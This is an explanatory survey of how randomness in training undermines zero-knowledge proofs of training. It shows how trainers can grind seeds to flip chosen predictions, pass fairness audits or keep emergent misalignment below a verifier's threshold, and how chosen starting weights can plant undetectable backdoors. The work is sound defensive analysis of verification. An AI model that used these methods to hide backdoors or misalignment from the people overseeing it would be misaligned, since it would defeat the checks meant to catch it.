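# Public randomness for weight initialization and minibatch sampling in verified training

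## What is left to chance in training, and who decides it?

Verified training means training a machine-learning model so that outsiders can check how the trainer did it. The trainer, usually a company, publishes evidence along with the model. A verifier, who may be a regulator, a customer or anyone else, checks that evidence, ideally with far less computing power than the training took. Often the trainer must also keep some information private. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firm whose credit-approval model faces complaints of unfairness. The firm wants to show, without handing over its customers' data or the model, that it followed the required procedure.

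Most of this evidence concerns the data and the algorithm, but training also uses random numbers, which someone has to supply. Public randomness is randomness that the verifier can check and the trainer could not choose.

Chance enters training at several points. Training adjusts a model's weights, a long list of numbers, in small steps until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. In a neural network, the weights start at random values so that they differ from one another, because units that start out identical receive identical updates and stay identical. The trainer then shuffles the examples and divides them into minibatches, small groups that each produce one update of the weights, and usually reshuffles after every pass through the data. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each update so that the network does not come to rely on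 any few of them.

### One seed, followed through a small run

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) write training as a function, Train(D, r) = w, that takes a dataset D and randomness r and returns the trained weights w. In practice, r is a seed, a short number such as 17, which the training program expands into as many random-looking numbers as the run needs. If the arithmetic is exact, D and r determine w.

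A toy example shows how much can depend on r. A model has a single weight w and predicts a delay of w days for every parcel. The data are four parcels, A, B, C and D, with delays of 0, 2, 4 and 10 days. Each update takes a minibatch of two parcels and moves w halfway towards their average delay. Training makes one pass over the data, which takes two updates.

Suppose seed 17 yields the starting weight w = 1 and the order A, B, C, D. The first minibatch, A and B, averages 1, so w stays at 1. The second, C and D, averages 7, so w moves to 4. If seed 18 yields the starting weight −1 and the order C, D, A, B, w moves first to 3 and then to 2. The first model predicts twice the delay of the second, although the trainer used the same data and algorithm both times and made no mistake.

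The arithmetic behind this is short. If w₀ is the starting weight and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two minibatches, the final weight is

w = w₀/4 + m₁/4 + m₂/2.

The second minibatch counts twice as much as the first. With w₀ = 0, the six ways to fill the two minibatches give final weights of 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3.25, 3.5 and 3.75. A trainer who wants the model to predict long delays would prefer to have C and D in the second minibatch.

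Many more passes with much smaller steps would bring all these runs close to 4, the average of the four delays. Some real models also have a single best solution, but Tan and colleagues point out that most training algorithms stop before reaching it, once the model is good enough. Neural networks generally have no single end point. A network also draws far more from its seed than the toy example does: millions of starting weights, a new shuffle for each pass, and a new dropout pattern for each update.

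### The cryptographic vocabulary

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives a completely different output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. The committer computes c = Com(m; s) from the message m and a salt s, a string of random bits, and publishes only c. The committer cannot later pass off a different message as the content of c. The salt keeps m secret. Without it, anyone who suspected that m was one of a few likely values could commit to each of them and see which result matched c. The same data have as many valid commitments as there are salts, which will matter for seeds.

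A *pseudorandom generator* is an algorithm that expands a seed into a long sequence. If the seed is drawn at random and kept secret, nobody can feasibly tell the sequence from a truly random one. This guarantee no longer applies if someone looks at the results of many seeds and picks one.

A *random oracle* is an idealised hash function. It returns a fresh, uniformly random value for each new input and the same value as before for a repeated input. Cryptographers prove protocols secure in this model, then use a real hash function in the oracle's place. Nobody can predict the output for an input without querying the oracle, but anyone may query as many inputs as their computing power allows.

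A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a public statement is true without revealing the secret information, called the witness, that makes it true. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover is the trainer. Garg and colleagues define the statement roughly as saying that the trainer has a model matching one commitment and a dataset matching another, and that the model results from training on that dataset with a given algorithm. The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments, and the algorithm's specification, such as the number of steps, the architecture, the learning rate and the batch size.

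Such a proof must be complete, meaning that an honest trainer can always produce one that the verifier accepts. It must also be sound, meaning that a dishonest trainer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a recent system for large language models, soundness prevents a trainer from replacing the committed weights or changing the declared architecture or training objective. Finally, the proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the truth of the statement.

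### What the proof leaves open

The usual one-sentence descriptions of these proofs do not mention the seed. Li and Fan (2025), who built a proof of training for recurrent neural networks, describe it as certifying that a model was trained on a committed dataset under a prescribed algorithm. For a randomized algorithm that sentence is incomplete, since the algorithm does not lead from the dataset to one model. It leads to a different model for each r. If the trainer holds the seed as part of the witness, what the proof establishes is this:

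there exist a dataset D, a seed r and salts s₁ and s₂ such that c_D = Com(D; s₁) and c_w = Com(Train(D, r); s₂).

The words "there exist" make the statement true if any seed leads from the committed data to the committed model. Suppose the trainer trains a thousand models, each with a different seed, keeps the one it likes best, number 412, and deletes the others. Seed 412 leads from the committed data to the committed model, so the statement is true, the trainer knows the witness, and the verifier accepts. The statement would be the same if the trainer had drawn seed 412 first and trained only once. In the parcel example, a trainer who wants C and D in the last minibatch needs to try about six seeds on average.

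Better cryptography inside the proof would not help, because soundness protects only against false statements. Tan and colleagues trace the problem to a change in whom one trusts. Accounts of machine learning ordinarily assume that the trainer draws random numbers faithfully. A proof of training exists because the verifier does not trust the trainer, yet this version lets the trainer choose one input of the computation. They call the exploit rejection sampling (others say grinding), and they found that a thousand seeds are enough for the trainer to benefit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity, the assurance that an output is the result of running a program on an input, from assurances about where the input came from. Because a seed is an input, a proof that covers only the computation provides no assurance about the seed's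 origin.

Committing to the seed as well as to the data does not close the gap, because a trainer can run the thousand trainings in private first and then commit to the seed whose result it prefers. The commitment fixes which seed the proof is about but does not constrain how the trainer chose it. It would help if r depended partly on a value that the trainer could not predict when fixing everything else.

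The gap disappears when training involves no chance. *ZKBoost* (2026) concerns proofs for XGBoost, a method that builds a model out of many decision trees. The paper formally defines the training function with the dataset as its only input, so each dataset has exactly one correct model and the trainer has no seed to choose. Neural networks are rarely trained without randomness.

### Who supplies the randomness in the early systems

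The formal definition in Garg and colleagues' paper includes the randomness. They write model = C(data, rand), where C is the public learning algorithm, and the trainer commits to data and rand together. Soundness then means that the only model anyone can get accepted for a given commitment is the one C produces from the committed data and rand. This holds for each value of rand separately, so it does not restrict the choice of value. Garg and colleagues state that they assume the commitment is generated honestly.

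Their protocol handles logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, and their largest test covered 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The starting weights are public and can be any vector. They are not part of the committed randomness, which has two components.

One random choice in training is the set of permutations that reorder the data between passes. The proof includes a check that each pass contains the same examples as the previous one, rearranged by the committed permutation. Any permutation satisfies this check, whether it came from a fair shuffle or from a trainer who preferred a certain order.

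The other random choice, which is less obvious, is in the rounding. The system computes with numbers of limited precision, so after each multiplication it has to drop the last m bits, and it does so by probabilistic rounding. The number 1.1, for example, rounds to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 2 with probability 0.1. The protocol adds a random mask between 0 and 2^m to the bits it is about to drop, and the result goes up by one if the addition carries over. The trainer supplies the masks and proves that each lies in the permitted range, but doesn't prove that they were chosen at random. A trainer could therefore pick a mask that forces a rounding up and still pass the check, although the effect of each rounding is tiny.

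In Garg and colleagues' definition, the trainer generates the randomness by default. They note in a remark that the verifier could generate it instead, to prevent a malicious selection, and that their protocols would adapt to this directly, but they do not develop the option.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extends proofs of training to deep networks. For a network with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights, the system proves each update in under a second. The trainer and verifier agree beforehand on the network's structure and the "training logic", which includes the number of steps, the optimization algorithm and the learning rate. The starting weights are not on that list. The security analysis groups them with the training examples and labels, which the trainer commits to privately. The paper gives no rule for drawing the starting weights or forming minibatches. Its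 soundness theorem covers incorrectly computed operations, so it does not cover the choice of starting weights.

The verifier in zkDL sends many random numbers, but they are all challenges for the proof. The trainer runs a block of training steps, commits to the resulting numbers, and only then receives random values that determine which combinations of the equations the trainer must prove. These values make cheating in the proof infeasible but don't affect the weights. Tan and colleagues appear to place zkDL among the systems whose randomness comes from the verifier. Going by Sun and colleagues' description of zkDL, that is right only for the challenges, and nothing in their protocol stops the trainer from choosing the starting weights.

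There is little evidence about who supplies the randomness in Kaizen, the system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their summary of the system gives no source for the starting weights or the minibatches. Tan and colleagues cite Kaizen as an example of a protocol in which the trainer proves possession of a dataset and a seed, but leave it out when they sort systems by where the seed comes from. In Kaizen, the trainer commits to the model after every iteration and attaches a short proof that covers all the training up to that point. For a network of 10 million weights, the proof is 1.36 megabytes regardless of the number of iterations. Abbaszadeh and colleagues state explicitly that nobody needs to fix that number in advance. This is convenient for an honest trainer, but it also lets a trainer decide when to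 stop after seeing how the run is going, unless the verifier insists on a number.

### The possible sources of a seed

The random seed can come from four sources. The trainer can draw it, as in ordinary training. The verifier can draw it and send it to the trainer before training begins. A hash function can produce it from something the trainer has already fixed, such as the dataset or a commitment to the dataset. The trainer can also take it from a random beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable, timestamped values at fixed times. A single run can combine several of these arrangements. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer first commits to the data and the model's initial state. The minibatches then either follow from a shared seed, so that the verifier can recompute which examples went into each, or stay hidden, in which case the trainer proves only that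 every example belongs to the committed data.

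## How much can a trainer gain by training many times and keeping one run?

A trainer who draws its own seed can draw another, train again, and keep the run it prefers. How much it gains depends on how many runs it can carry out and how much models trained from different seeds differ. Two short formulas give the effect of the number of runs, but the differences between models have to be measured by experiment.

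### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one run with a fresh seed produces the outcome the trainer wants, such as a refusal for one particular loan applicant. One run misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one run succeeds is therefore

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The chance that at least one of N runs gives the result the trainer wants is at most Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. This limit is close to the exact chance when Np is small. With p = 1/1000 and N = 1000, the limit is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway, and the exact chance is 63%. The trainer needs 1/p runs on average to get the result once.

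The limit is useful to a verifier. If the trainer could not have afforded more than a thousand runs, an outcome that honest training produces once in a billion runs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of turning up. Grinding therefore cannot plant anything elaborate. Suppose a hidden pattern requires 100 starting weights to have particular signs, each of them a coin flip. Then p is 2^−100, or about 10^−30, and no trainer will find the pattern by redrawing seeds. (A trainer who writes the starting weights by hand does not face this obstacle, which is the subject of the next section.)

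Often the trainer wants a high score and not a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the score follows a bell curve across seeds, with standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread around the mean. The probability that a run lies more than z standard deviations above the mean is less than e^(−z²/2). Among N runs, the expected number that far up is less than N·e^(−z²/2), which falls to 1 at z = √(2 ln N). On average, the best of N runs lies no further than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. That gives at most 3.7σ for a thousand runs and 5.3σ for a million. The exact averages are a little lower:

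| Runs | Chance of getting a 1-in-1,000 outcome | Average position of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5σ above the mean |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 4.9σ |

Going from a thousand runs to a million takes a thousand times as much compute and adds only 1.6σ to the expected best score, so the gain in score depends mostly on σ. If the trainer instead wants a rare event, the chance of getting it grows almost in proportion to the number of runs until success is likely.

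### The thousand-seed experiment

Tan and colleagues tested grinding on logistic regression with five public datasets, using three quarters of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. They trained a reference model with seed 0, then 1,000 more models with seeds 1 to 1,000, changing nothing else. For each test record, they checked whether any of the 1,000 models put it in the opposite class from the reference model.

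They sorted the records by the probability that the reference model assigned to them. A prediction counted as unconfident if this probability was between 0.45 and 0.55, and as confident otherwise.

| Dataset | Records | Confident predictions flipped by some seed | Unconfident predictions flipped by some seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (health survey) | 246,013 | 1.50% | 48.90% |
| Bank (marketing) | 45,211 | 3.32% | 45.50% |
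| Adult (income) | 30,162 | 3.67% | 43.48% |
| Chess2 (positions) | 1,048,575 | 13.40% | 44.63% |
| Chess1 (positions) | 524,287 | 13.54% | 44.60% |

"Confident" is a loose term here, since it includes a probability of 0.56. Still, a trainer who wants to change the decision about one particular person has a real chance of doing so with a thousand runs that each take little compute.

The percentages are the shares of records that at least one seed flips. Different seeds may flip different records, so no single model need differ from the reference on 13.5% of the confident Chess1 predictions. If each of the flipped records had flipped under exactly one seed, the average model would have differed on only 0.0135% of confident predictions. The true average could lie anywhere between that figure and 13.5%. The experiment therefore measures the trainer's power over one prediction chosen in advance,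 not over many at once.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines *ambiguity* as the share of cases that at least one of a set of competing models flips, and *discrepancy* as the largest share that any single model flips. Tan and colleagues measured ambiguity. Discrepancy can be much smaller. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, a single competing model could change 17% of the predictions. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) gives the corresponding ambiguity as 44%. The competing models include any near-optimal model, whether or not some seed leads to it, so these figures do not measure grinding itself.

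Logistic regression has a single best solution, and runs that come close to it make almost identical predictions. In another experiment in the same paper, Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the Adult data and calculated that the weights of every one lay within a distance of 0.00001 of the best solution, which is too close to flip a confident prediction. Yet the attack flipped 3.67% of confident predictions on the same dataset, and the paper gives 1,000 passes over the data for both experiments. The attack's models must have ended much further from the optimum, perhaps because of a different setting for regularization, a penalty on large weights that also speeds up convergence. The flips therefore show what a trainer can do with incompletely trained models, not that logistic regression is inherently open to grinding. Tan and colleagues' remedy, a proof that the finished model is near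 the optimum, relies on models that close to it making almost identical predictions.

### Average accuracy in neural networks

A neural network usually has many good solutions, so runs with different seeds still differ in accuracy after longer training. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the accuracies followed a bell curve, the best run would be expected to reach about 90.9% and the worst about 89.1%. The actual extremes were 90.83% and 89.01%. Picard also trained with 500 seeds for twice as long, and the standard deviation fell only to 0.20 points.

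Picard points out that computer-vision researchers would consider a difference of this size a significant advance. But Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that the luckiest network is hardly any better than the others on other images. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times. Average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the network with the best score on one half was not above average on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points.

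Jordan used the full results to estimate how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points, compared with 0.15 on the test set. Even a trainer who could measure true accuracy exactly would therefore gain only about 0.1 points by choosing the best of a thousand runs. A trainer who chooses by score on a public test set would gain about 0.5 points on that test set but almost nothing on new images.

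Jordan also derives how much test scores should vary between runs on tasks with two classes. The derivation assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30% of them label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. The variance of the test score is then approximately e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. With 10% errors and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is √(0.1/20,000), or 0.22 points, and the best of a thousand runs scores about 0.7 points too high. With 1,000 examples, it scores about 2.3 points too high. A verifier can shrink this gain with a larger test, or avoid most of it by testing on examples that the trainer did not have when choosing the seed.

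Jordan found two exceptions. The first was fine-tuning BERT-large, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between seeds, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base, so some seeds really were better. The second was testing on images unlike the training images. Networks trained on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of objects, compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. A trainer could exploit this by picking a network that does unusually well or badly in unfamiliar conditions, and a test on familiar data would hardly show it.

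Averages are also fairly steady for language models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (essentially, weights). Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out as failures, both at the largest size. For a model with 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds, but the score on one grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

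An average over many benchmarks can hide larger variation on individual benchmarks. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on several benchmarks varied widely across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The models' ability to predict ordinary text varied much less. Much of the benchmark variation remained when every run used the same data order and only the starting weights differed.

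Controlling one source of chance is therefore not enough. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the variation in loss, which reflects errors in predicting text, for models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each arrangement. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If a rule fixed the starting weights but let the trainer choose the data order, the trainer could still exploit almost the whole spread by training many times and keeping the best run. The spread is small in this case. The best of a thousand runs would have a loss about 0.027 below average, which would lower perplexity, a more familiar measure of the same errors, by less than 3%.

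### Single predictions

Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in their seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. If the models chose each of four options equally often, that would mean they gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

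Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found similar differences after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. Agreement was highest in judging whether film reviews are positive, where two models fine-tuned with different seeds gave the same answer 98% of the time. It was lowest in choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, at about 68%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85% for all seeds, yet two models still disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

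In Jordan's 60,000 runs, 36.2% of the networks labelled one test photograph correctly. At that rate, a trainer needs fewer than three runs on average to get a network that labels it correctly, and fewer than two to get one that labels it wrongly. A trainer has little power to change the result in cases where nearly all runs agree, because a run that gives a different result is then very rare.

The task quickly becomes harder when the trainer has several targets. In the same data, 60.7% of the networks labelled a second photograph correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan found that errors on almost all pairs of test images were nearly independent. The probabilities of several chosen outcomes therefore multiply, so a trainer that wants k particular flips, each with probability p, needs about 1/p^k runs.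 At p = 10%, one flip takes about ten runs and five flips take about 100,000.

Near-independence also makes a single flip hard to detect. A network that mislabels the chosen photograph is, on average, as accurate as any other on the remaining photographs, so a verifier who checks its overall accuracy will see nothing unusual.

### Results for subgroups

Fairness experiments show that a trainer can have more influence over a whole group of people than independent errors would allow. If errors were independent, the flips in a large group would mostly cancel out. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict from US census data whether a person's income is high. They measured fairness by average odds, which compares how often the model correctly or wrongly predicts a high income for men and for women.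 Across 50 runs, the gap between men and women varied widely while overall performance barely changed.

Most of the variation came from the data order. Among runs with the same order but different starting weights, fairness scores rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 among runs with the same starting weights but different orders. The most recent minibatches mattered most, as in the parcel example. Ganesh and colleagues further trained 1,000 networks with different training histories on the same sequence of minibatches. The longer the shared sequence, the more alike the networks' fairness scores became.

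Predictions for small groups were the most likely to change. High-earning women were rare in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at some point in late training was almost twice that of any other group. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* reports a similar imbalance for near-optimal models in general, using data on violent reoffending. For 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people, at least one competing model gave a different prediction.

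Choosing among seeds is more promising for passing a fairness check than for raising accuracy. The trainer only needs to keep the seed with the smallest measured fairness gap. As with a lucky test score, the gain may not last, because Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness changed considerably even from one pass over the data to the next.

### Skills and rare behaviours

The bell curve is a poor approximation when runs fall into two separate clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

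They found the same division in an existing language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomized the weights of its last attention layer and output layer and continued training. When a tenth of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, one group of runs had not learned the format and answered almost none correctly, while another scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. With a larger share of such questions, or with a model three times the size, all 80 runs learned the format.

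Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw a similar pattern in full training runs. They tested whether PolyPythias models could continue a repeated sequence, using ten seeds at each of the five sizes. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, though at different times.

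In such cases the success formula applies directly, with p as the share of runs that learn the skill. Near the threshold, p may be a half or a tenth, and a few runs are enough to get a model with the skill or one without it. Far above the threshold, almost every seed succeeds, so removing the skill by grinding would take impractically many runs. Nobody has published hundreds of full training runs at the scale of the largest current models, so we don't know how many of their skills are near a threshold.

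Recent fine-tuning studies use much larger models but very few seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models of 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. Much of it came from logic questions, where one new seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Yet all three runs reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek, a behaviour that the training data strongly determined.

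Three runs are too few to show how often the low result occurs. If it occurs in about a third of runs, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos tentatively suggest, a trainer could almost always get it or avoid it by training several times and keeping one run.

For rare and harmful behaviour, the most relevant evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. These three split cases are limited evidence that the seed matters, because they counted an effect only if it was statistically significant, and the measured change went in the same direction for both seeds in all three. For a 70-billion-parameter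 Llama model, the loss of alignment was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second result was significant. But a trainer who wants to hide the effect of bad data only needs a seed that keeps it below the verifier's threshold.

### The price of an attempt

A full run can be very short. Picard's image classifier took 30 seconds to train and evaluate on one graphics processor, and all 10,000 runs took about 83 hours. Full runs of large language models are expensive. Ganesh and colleagues cite a price of about $450,000 for training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $450 million. Ten attempts would cost $4.5 million and give the trainer an average gain of 1.5σ on a score, or a 65% chance of getting an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten.

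Fine-tuning costs less than pretraining because it starts from an existing model. Picard fine-tuned three pretrained image models with 50 seeds each, at two to four hours per run. Each of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs took only 43 updates. Cost can still limit the number of seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm their largest effect, and they could not afford that many. But a company that has paid for one large pretraining run can usually pay for many short fine-tuning runs. If fine-tuning has its own seed, the trainer can keep the pretrained model and redraw only that seed.

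Stopping bad runs early could save more compute. If the trainer can recognise a bad run after a fraction f of the training, N attempts take roughly as much compute as fN full runs, plus the rest of the run it keeps. How small f can be depends on the outcome. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict the final accuracy of their 410-million-parameter models from statistics of the weights during training. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so f was about 0.84, and a thousand attempts would still have taken as much compute as about 840 full runs.

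A trainer can also gain by using an unreliable early sign of the final score to choose a run. If the sign and the final score are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ, choosing the run with the best early sign out of N raises the final score by ρ times the gain from choosing the best final score. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand partial runs would yield 1.6σ instead of 3.2σ.

Some behaviours are visible sooner. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a skill appeared, it stayed for the rest of training. A trainer who wants the skill can therefore stop searching as soon as one run shows it, but cannot safely discard a run that has not shown it yet. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, harmful answers became measurable after 8 to 36 of about 40 steps, depending on the model and the seed. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, would let a trainer drop many unwanted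 runs before the end.

Testing seeds on a small model does not help a trainer find a lucky seed for a large one. Zhao and colleagues note that the starting weights one seed gives to models of different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

A trainer uses the least compute per attempt by choosing among models from a single run. Ganesh and colleagues compared the fairness scores of 200 finished runs with those of one run after each pass from the 100th to the 300th, and found nearly the same distribution. The last 50 passes of one run produced results as extreme as the final results of 50 runs, with a fiftieth of the compute. A trainer who may decide when to stop can keep the best of these models. A verifier can prevent this by fixing the number of passes in advance, but some schemes, such as Kaizen, do not require that.

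Even with a fixed number of passes, the computation needed to try many runs depends on how the random numbers are generated. Under the protocol of Garg and colleagues, the trainer may reorder the data between passes in any way. With networks like those of Ganesh and colleagues, a trainer could then complete 299 of 300 passes once and try a thousand orders for the last pass, using little more computation than four full runs. If one seed determines every permutation, the trainer can't do this, because a new order for the last pass requires a new seed and therefore a new run from the beginning.

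The time needed to generate a proof doesn't deter a trainer from training many times, because the trainer proves only the run it keeps. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' method would need about 145 hours to prove 1,000 passes of logistic regression on a dataset the size of Heart. If each training run took one minute, a thousand runs would take about 17 hours, adding about a tenth to the total time.

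A large number of discarded runs does not show that the trainer meant to cheat. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) advises researchers to optimise the seed like any other setting, such as the size of the updates. When Tan and colleagues measured their own system's performance, they trained 1,000 models for each dataset and proved the one closest to the optimum, which they describe as what a trainer would naturally do.

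## What can a trainer do who picks the random numbers instead of drawing them?

A trainer who grinds can only choose among the numbers that seeds produce. Some systems allow much more freedom, such as zkDL in the choice of starting weights and the protocol of Garg and colleagues in the data order. In these systems, the trainer can work out which numbers it wants and use them directly.

### Backdoors planted in the starting weights

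A backdoor is a hidden way to change a model's output, known only to whoever planted it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on fresh applications, and the model does well. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

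In their formal definition, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a model together with a key. The second takes the key and any input, and returns a slightly different input that the model puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The strict version, white-box undetectability, requires this even if the algorithm can inspect all the weights and the training data.

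Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any model by attaching a component that checks the input for a secret digital signature. A proof of training would rule this out, since the prescribed algorithm never produces such a component. Two further constructions would pass verification because the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only by choosing the random numbers.

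A trainer who picks the random numbers can plant a backdoor in a network trained with random Fourier features. This method uses a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random from a bell curve and never change. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, and training adjusts only the weights that combine these cosines into a decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any data, a trainer can replace the hidden weights with ones that have a secret structure. Adding a key to an input then reverses the sign of the cosines and therefore the decision. If the input has d features, the key changes about d^ε of them, where ε can be any small positive number. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, the key changes about ten features.

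The backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe, because an efficient program that recognised the planted weights would also solve those problems. It stays undetectable even if the trainer publishes all the random numbers it used. The other construction is for ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. It depends on a different assumption, that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

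It is less clear how much power the cosine key gives. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that using it changes the input far less than the manipulations that ordinary models are accidentally vulnerable to. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the same model.

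Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine backdoor with ordinary scientific Python software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. With 64 input features and 1,200 hidden units, their backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for an honest one. Adding the key to the inputs flipped 87% of predictions, and up to 99.9% after they tightened one parameter. Adding a random false key flipped about 49%, so an attacker who can test inputs on the model would probably need only a few random shifts to flip a given prediction without the real key.

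The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this weakness and works for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that maps n inputs to a much smaller number m of outputs, and training must not change it. The later layers, which the trainer may otherwise train as usual, must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

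The trainer's key is then a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. Adding it to any input barely changes the model's output, which is the reverse of the loan example. In a security system, two different inputs with nearly identical outputs could cause a false match or hide a real difference. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with the ratio n/m.

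In a small test with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, adding the key changed the first layer's output by about 0.0000000002. Without the key, the smallest change that three search methods could find was between 0.03 and 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover planting a key this strong. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that such matrices are still infeasible to detect.

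All these theorems about chosen randomness assume that the first layer keeps its initial weights throughout training. Most neural networks train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors survive that. Nobody has proved that planted initial weights can put an undetectable backdoor into a network trained this way, or that they cannot.

### Why no test of the weights can settle the matter

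The simplest check is to compare the distribution of the starting weights with the prescribed one, but this misses any attack that only rearranges the weights, because their histogram stays the same. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind by Grosse and colleagues, who rearranged the starting weights so that many ReLU units output zero for nearly every input and stop learning.

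A test that considers the weights' positions might catch this attack, which gathers the lowest weights in certain rows and columns. The cosine backdoor is harder to detect. Collins and colleagues applied six general tests, some to the planted weights and some to the model's outputs, checking, for example, whether the weights followed a bell curve and whether the matrix had unusually strong directions. None found a significant difference from an honest model. Collins and colleagues caution that they used at most 128 input features, and that nobody has shown the lattice problems to be hard at that size. A specialised test might therefore still detect the backdoor.

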